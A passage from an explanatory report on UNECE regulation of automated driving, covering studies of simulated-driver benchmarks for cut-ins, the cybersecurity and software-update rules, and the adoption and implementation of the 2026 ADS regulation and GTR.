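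de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, compared the models using drone recordings of German motorways. They took 362 cut-ins and simulated each at ten following distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds, which gave 3,620 simulations. A driver based on the cut-in formula crashed 349 times, the regulation's original simulated driver 538 times and the fuzzy model 387 times. A fourth model, developed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, crashed 266 times.

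Many of these following distances are unrealistically short, so the totals are not crash rates. The difference between models is more informative. In the same situations, the worst model crashed twice as often as the best, so the number of collisions counted as "preventable" depends heavily on which simulated driver an authority uses. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reached the same conclusion.

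The study also found that simulations matched the recorded traffic better when the other car could speed up or slow down during the cut-in. The formula assumes the other car's speed stays constant. The two researchers recommended requiring manufacturers to justify such simplifications.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested the two simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that filmed volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, a slower car cut in and the human driver braked in time. The researchers replaced the human's braking with each model's response. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

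The original model braked in 34 cases, in 27 of them later than the human. The median delay across the 34 was half a second. It crashed three times. It starts to react only once the other car has moved 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, and its reaction time is the same however fast the other car is moving sideways. The fuzzy model did not crash, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases. In one case, it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away.

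If the simulated driver reacts too slowly, some avoidable crashes will count as unpreventable, making the standard too lenient. But the standard may be stricter than any real driver could meet if the simulated driver brakes at every small movement.

The sample somewhat favours the humans because the researchers chose near-crashes, in which the driver had by definition avoided a collision. But a model of a careful driver should not crash where ordinary volunteers did not, so the three crashes are strong evidence against the original model. The practical effect is limited because both models are only guidance. The study did not test the binding cut-in formula.

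### Approving the company and then the vehicle

Unlike brakes, which can be tested when a vehicle is new, software may face new kinds of attack years after the vehicle's sale. Guichard therefore listed cybersecurity among the subjects that require rules for a vehicle's whole lifetime.

Nos. 155 and 156 therefore divide approval into two steps. Under No. 155, the authority first approves the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for dealing with attacks and weaknesses. It then approves the security of the vehicle type. Under No. 156, the authority approves the manufacturer's system for managing software updates before it approves the vehicle type.

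Each step covers a risk that the other could miss. A company with excellent procedures might still design a car whose brakes an attacker could reach through the entertainment system, and a car that is secure when approved might come from a company with no plan for flaws discovered two years later.

An ALKS must comply with No. 155, and with No. 156 if it accepts updates. The manufacturer gives the approved software an identifier so that authorities can tell which version a vehicle is running.

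UN Regulation No. 160, on event data recorders (EDRs), came later and is not limited to automated vehicles. If a vehicle has both an EDR and a DSSAD, investigators must be able to retrieve, along with the crash data, the DSSAD's entries from the 30 seconds before the EDR was triggered.

### What the framework document added

Much of this work began before the framework document. Germany circulated a consolidated draft of the lane-keeping regulation on 10 January 2019, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, two months before Japan offered to merge the papers that became the framework document. Guichard wrote in later slides that WP.29 had agreed the ALKS rules under the document "to complete activities initiated before it". The cybersecurity task force also predated the document.

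The framework document gave lane keeping a deadline of March 2020. GRVA's papers include three revisions of the draft from one week that February, and WP.29 adopted the regulation in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions* (2020) shows that the agenda item for the vote also listed a progress review of the framework document's activities. WP.29 was therefore using the document to track the work, and the deadline probably helped prevent delay.

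This deadline may not have caused the limit to passenger cars. In early June 2019, before WP.29 adopted the document, OICA was already complaining about the priority given to cars, so the "given timeline" may have been an older one.

The DSSAD is the best evidence that the framework document contributed directly to the first regulation. The group responsible for the DSSAD received its mandate alongside the document, with lane keeping as its first task. By 28 February 2020, a version of the draft regulation included the group's input, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulators would probably have wanted a record of who was driving in any level 3 car even without the framework document, but the document gave the task to a specialised group in time for the first regulation.

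The common safety test is harder to credit to the framework document. The wording in No. 157 is very close to the document's safety vision, but the European Commission and Japan used similar language in their guidance. No. 157 does not restrict the test to injuries, which makes its version more like the Commission's than the framework document's. The drafters may have taken the phrase from either, and the cut-in formula that gave it a precise meaning does not appear in the framework document.

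The case for the document's influence is weakest for cybersecurity and software updates. By early March 2020, the task force had finished its first drafts and a testing phase, and was only refining the texts. These rules were also needed regardless of automation. All new cars in the European Union have been connected since 2018, according to Guichard, and a connected car needs protection from attackers even when a human is driving. Nos. 155 and 156 would almost certainly have been adopted without the framework document, though perhaps not at the same session as No. 157.

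## From guidelines to the global regulation of 2026

UN Regulation No. 157 covered a single use case. FRAV and VMAD had the larger task of preparing rules for any automated driving system (ADS). Their work led to two regulations, which WP.29 adopted in June 2026.

### Two sets of guidelines

FRAV described what an ADS must be able to do in normal traffic, in dangerous situations and after a failure, and how it should interact with its users. VMAD worked out how to check that an ADS meets these requirements. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, calls the result the New Assessment/Test Method. The method combines an audit of the manufacturer, simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring of vehicles in service.

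These methods are combined because each has gaps. To test how a system responds to a child running out from between parked cars, for example, engineers can vary the child's distance, the light and the car's speed thousands of times in simulation, but the results are only as good as the software model of the sensors and brakes. On a test track, they can repeat a few of these runs with a dummy and compare the real braking with the simulated braking. Road tests expose the system to events that nobody thought of simulating, although a child may not run out once in months of driving. The audit examines how the company identified such hazards and what it did about them. Monitoring after sale reveals cases that the other methods missed.

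GRVA's chair presented drafts from both groups to WP.29 in March 2022. According to UNECE, the European Commission's representative fully supported them and said their concepts had also informed the European Union's legislation on ADSs. The American representative considered FRAV's text too immature and advised against issuing it as an official document for the next session, even though the United States was one of FRAV's three co-leaders. The record contains no similar objection to VMAD's draft.

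The European Commission had a practical reason to accept unfinished texts, since the European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles came out in 2022. Those rules require a manufacturer to document that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" and to have a safety management system. Both requirements later appeared in the UN regulations.

FRAV's and VMAD's work became a single set of guidelines, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2024/39, on safety requirements, assessments and test methods. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2024), WP.29 endorsed the guidelines in November 2024 and asked the secretariat to publish them as a brochure. By then, another group was already drafting the regulations.

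### One drafting group and a deadline

In November 2023, WP.29 decided to develop a UN Regulation and a GTR together by June 2026. According to UNECE, it chose the work of FRAV and VMAD as the basis and the framework document as a guide. WP.29 also replaced the two groups with a single informal working group on ADS and provided for at least two workshops a year. The British representative, supported by the European Union, asked for a timeline for the new group to report against. The United States announced that it would sponsor the GTR.

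Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States led the new group. These leaders included all four sponsors of the framework document. The secretaries came from the carmakers' associations AAPC and OICA, the Japanese standards centre JASIC, and SAE International.

The International Telecommunication Union warned in 2023 that the rules should treat vehicles with a driver separately from vehicles such as driverless shuttles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes how the group nevertheless wrote common requirements for level 3 and above. The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This addressed OICA's old complaint that cars came before lorries.

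GRVA approved both drafts in January 2026, with some passages still in square brackets. At its May session, experts noticed that the group had left out the agreed content of one working paper, and they corrected the texts. They also discussed a proposal from Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, to count animals as "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviour among the situations a system might face, but some experts asked whether the proposal would require vehicles to respond to insects. They postponed the question until July.

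### Rules that assume a driver

A driverless vehicle must also meet the ordinary rules on brakes, mirrors and lamps, many of which refer to a driver. OICA raised this in March 2022 and suggested a review. The American representative proposed first identifying the relevant rules and then examining their requirements and tests. WP.29 asked all its working parties to complete a screening by March 2023.

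The amendments took longer. France's representative reported in November 2025 that some might miss the June 2026 target, according to UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). In March 2026 he presented an overview of 93 proposed amendments, some still under review.

Two examples show what the screening involved. Brake assist normally strengthens a driver's emergency braking. UNECE's *UN R139* (2026) proposed that it not affect the brakes while an ADS is active, since the ADS does its own braking. UN Regulation No. 159 covers systems that warn drivers of heavy vehicles about people close in front of the vehicle as it moves off. UNECE's *UN R159* (2026) proposed exempting certain automated vehicles without manual controls on board, because they have no driver to warn.

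In a similar US review, the vehicle safety agency NHTSA examined how 81 federal standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

### What WP.29 adopted in June 2026

Governments adopted the two regulations in separate votes on 24 June 2026. CTV News reported that more than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on the UN Regulation, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the GTR under the 1998 Agreement.

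According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group had told WP.29 in March that the rules relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Regulation No. 157, by comparison, has a formula for when a car must avoid a vehicle cutting in.

The **safety management system** is the company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, from the vehicle's design to the end of its life. An authority or other assessor audits it.

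Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the **safety case** as "a structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car can cope with children hidden by parked vehicles, argue that the car slows down near parked vehicles and reacts quickly, and support this with simulations and track tests. The assessor can challenge any of these steps.

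Under the UN Regulation, the approval authority reviews the safety case. The GTR lets each country choose the assessor, because a country with self-certification may have no such authority. In June, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposed removing a remaining reference to an "approval authority" from the GTR.

**Testing** combines simulation, track and road tests, as in VMAD's method. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. The June amendments also proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. A model that accurately reproduces dry roads, for example, may be useless for icy ones.

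**In-service reporting** requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after sale and report significant safety events. The January draft's thresholds included injuries that need "medical attention" and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry association, objected that the first could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor bump might disable a sensor and force a tow without any real danger. These are fair criticisms of the thresholds as measures of harm, but regulators have reason to collect reports of less serious events too, because a minor collision can reveal a fault that could later kill someone.

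The **DSSAD** rules are in an annex, with general requirements in the main text. Recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs call for a record of when the system switches on or off, leaves its operational design domain (ODD) or starts a fallback. They also call for continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision. The June amendments to the GTR made images mandatory from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the triggering event. Investigators should learn much more about why a crash happened from the new recorder than from the one for No. 157, which mainly logs individual events.

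### The new safety standard

The 2019 safety vision prohibited "non-tolerable risk", which it explained as injuries and deaths in foreseeable and preventable accidents. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, the 2026 rules require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

"Unreasonable" is no more precise than "non-tolerable", and the framework document already used "unreasonable" under system safety. The important addition to the 2019 vision is the human benchmark. The January draft of the GTR also had a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", without limiting this to collisions that injure someone. Foreseeability still matters in validation, because assessors check whether the manufacturer has considered all reasonably foreseeable conditions.

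The benchmark helps in assessing the case of the child who appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. A human driver could not stop in time from that speed, but a careful driver might already have slowed to 20 km/h beside the parked cars and would then stop in about 10.5 metres. On that reading, an ADS that kept to 40 km/h and hit the child would fall short of the standard.

The rules leave the manufacturer considerable freedom to define this careful driver. Under a July 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed to be better. Under No. 157, the choice of simulated driver could double the number of collisions in the same cut-ins. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the 2026 standard with quite different levels of safety unless assessors examine their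 benchmarks closely.

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) outlines the draft GTR, which has parts on driving, user interaction, the manufacturer, testing, the safety case and monitoring after sale. The table compares the 2019 topics with these provisions.

| Topic in 2019 | Provision in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | No unreasonable risk; at least the level of a competent and careful human driver; compliance with traffic rules | Changed: human benchmark added |
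| Failsafe response | Fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" | Kept under a new name |
| HMI | Rules on handing over control, the user's attention and foreseeable misuse | Kept and expanded |
| OEDR | Avoiding collisions, as part of the whole driving task | Kept, but no longer a separate part |
| ODD | The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system operates | Kept |
| Validation | Safety management system, safety case and several kinds of test | Kept and greatly expanded |
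| Cybersecurity | Required capability; No. 155 has detailed rules for type approval | Kept |
| Software updates | Required capability; No. 156 has detailed rules for type approval | Kept |
| EDR and DSSAD | DSSAD in an annex; EDRs in separate regulations | DSSAD kept, EDR handled elsewhere |
| Maintenance and inspection | Monitoring by the manufacturer, but no separate part on inspection | Changed |
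| Consumer education | No separate part | Dropped as a main topic |
| Crashworthiness | No separate part; existing crash rules continue to apply | Dropped as a main topic |
| Post-crash behaviour | The vehicle stays where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise (January draft) | Kept |
| None | Reporting of safety events after sale | Added |

The new rules are in some ways less specific than No. 157 about how a driver takes over. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed two requirements that No. 157 already contains. The vehicle would suspend activities such as films on its own screens at the start of a handover, and it would give stronger warnings to a driver who does not respond.

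### When the rules take effect

In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA expected implementation in late 2026 or early 2027. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), which was sent to the parties on 30 July 2026, the UN Regulation, No. 185, will enter into force on 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. Blocking it would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

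The GTR, now No. 26, has no such waiting period. The June vote established it, and it takes effect in each country only through national law. According to NHTSA's notice, a party that decides it cannot incorporate the GTR gives WP.29 its reasons in writing.

In March 2024, CLEPA's representative told WP.29 that the effectiveness of global requirements would depend on their proper transposition into national or regional law. The four sponsors' plans support this view.

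Inside Global Tech expected the European Union to include No. 185 in its type-approval system soon after adoption, with Japan likely to follow.

China is writing mandatory national standards based on the GTR. They will add more detailed technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems and stronger rules on user training and information, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A car that meets the GTR may therefore need further changes or tests before its manufacturer can sell it in China.

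The United States has gone no further than voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA began consulting on an update to its ADS guidance in July 2026 and is accepting comments until July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, as well as maintenance, crashworthiness and post-crash behaviour, three of the topics that had no expert group in 2020.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the GTR but saw obstacles to making it American law. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own cars. The Alliance argued that nobody can yet measure "competent and careful" driving objectively, and that a federal standard cannot simply incorporate traffic laws that differ between states and often require judgement. It also criticised the simulation rules as too prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications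 of individual staff. The legal objection is serious, but without an agreed performance measure, examining how a company works is one of the few checks a regulator has.

### Work after adoption

FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, described the regulations as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology. GRVA's work since June fits this description. In September it set up a workshop, with a mandate until November 2028, where governments and industry can compare how they apply the two regulations. ADS2, a proposed successor to the drafting group, would submit amendments by January 2029 and take over work on the DSSAD. The group's first meeting was due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

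The successor group has several difficult subjects to consider. The United Kingdom has found that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment, and that some assessments have no matching requirement. Japan wants to examine "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision-making. Investigators may be unable to establish why such a model acted as it did, which also makes a safety case harder to support.

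### Table 1 and the document's present status

WP.29 has repeatedly updated Table 1, the framework document's work programme, but has not changed the 2019 principles. The steering committee AC.2 drafted an update in 2021, and GRVA completed it. WP.29 endorsed it that June with the deadlines for event data recorders still in square brackets. In November it adopted the final version without the brackets, according to UNECE.

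The next update extended the cybersecurity group's mandate to November 2024. WP.29 endorsed this update in November 2022, along with a review of data storage practices and recommendations on external lights for automated vehicles. UNECE's *AV Framework Document* (2022) shows that WP.29 adopted the formal version, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2023/43, in 2023. The update in UNECE's *Vehicle automation* (2023) added the arrangements for the new ADS group, and WP.29 adopted it in March 2024.

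In January 2026, GRVA's chair proposed another update, listed as UNECE's *AV framework* (2026), for the June session of WP.29. The American representative suggested that GRVA also examine the first part of the document, which contains the principles. Other delegates mostly discussed which groups should continue. Australia suggested a flatter structure for GRVA, while OICA wanted to merge the ADS group with the workshops. GRVA postponed the discussion of its structure until May.

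WP.29 may have acted on the proposal in June or November, but as of 1 December 2026, UNECE's session records on the framework document contained nothing later than May. The March 2024 version of Table 1 is therefore the latest that WP.29 is known to have adopted, and there is no record of a revision of the principles.
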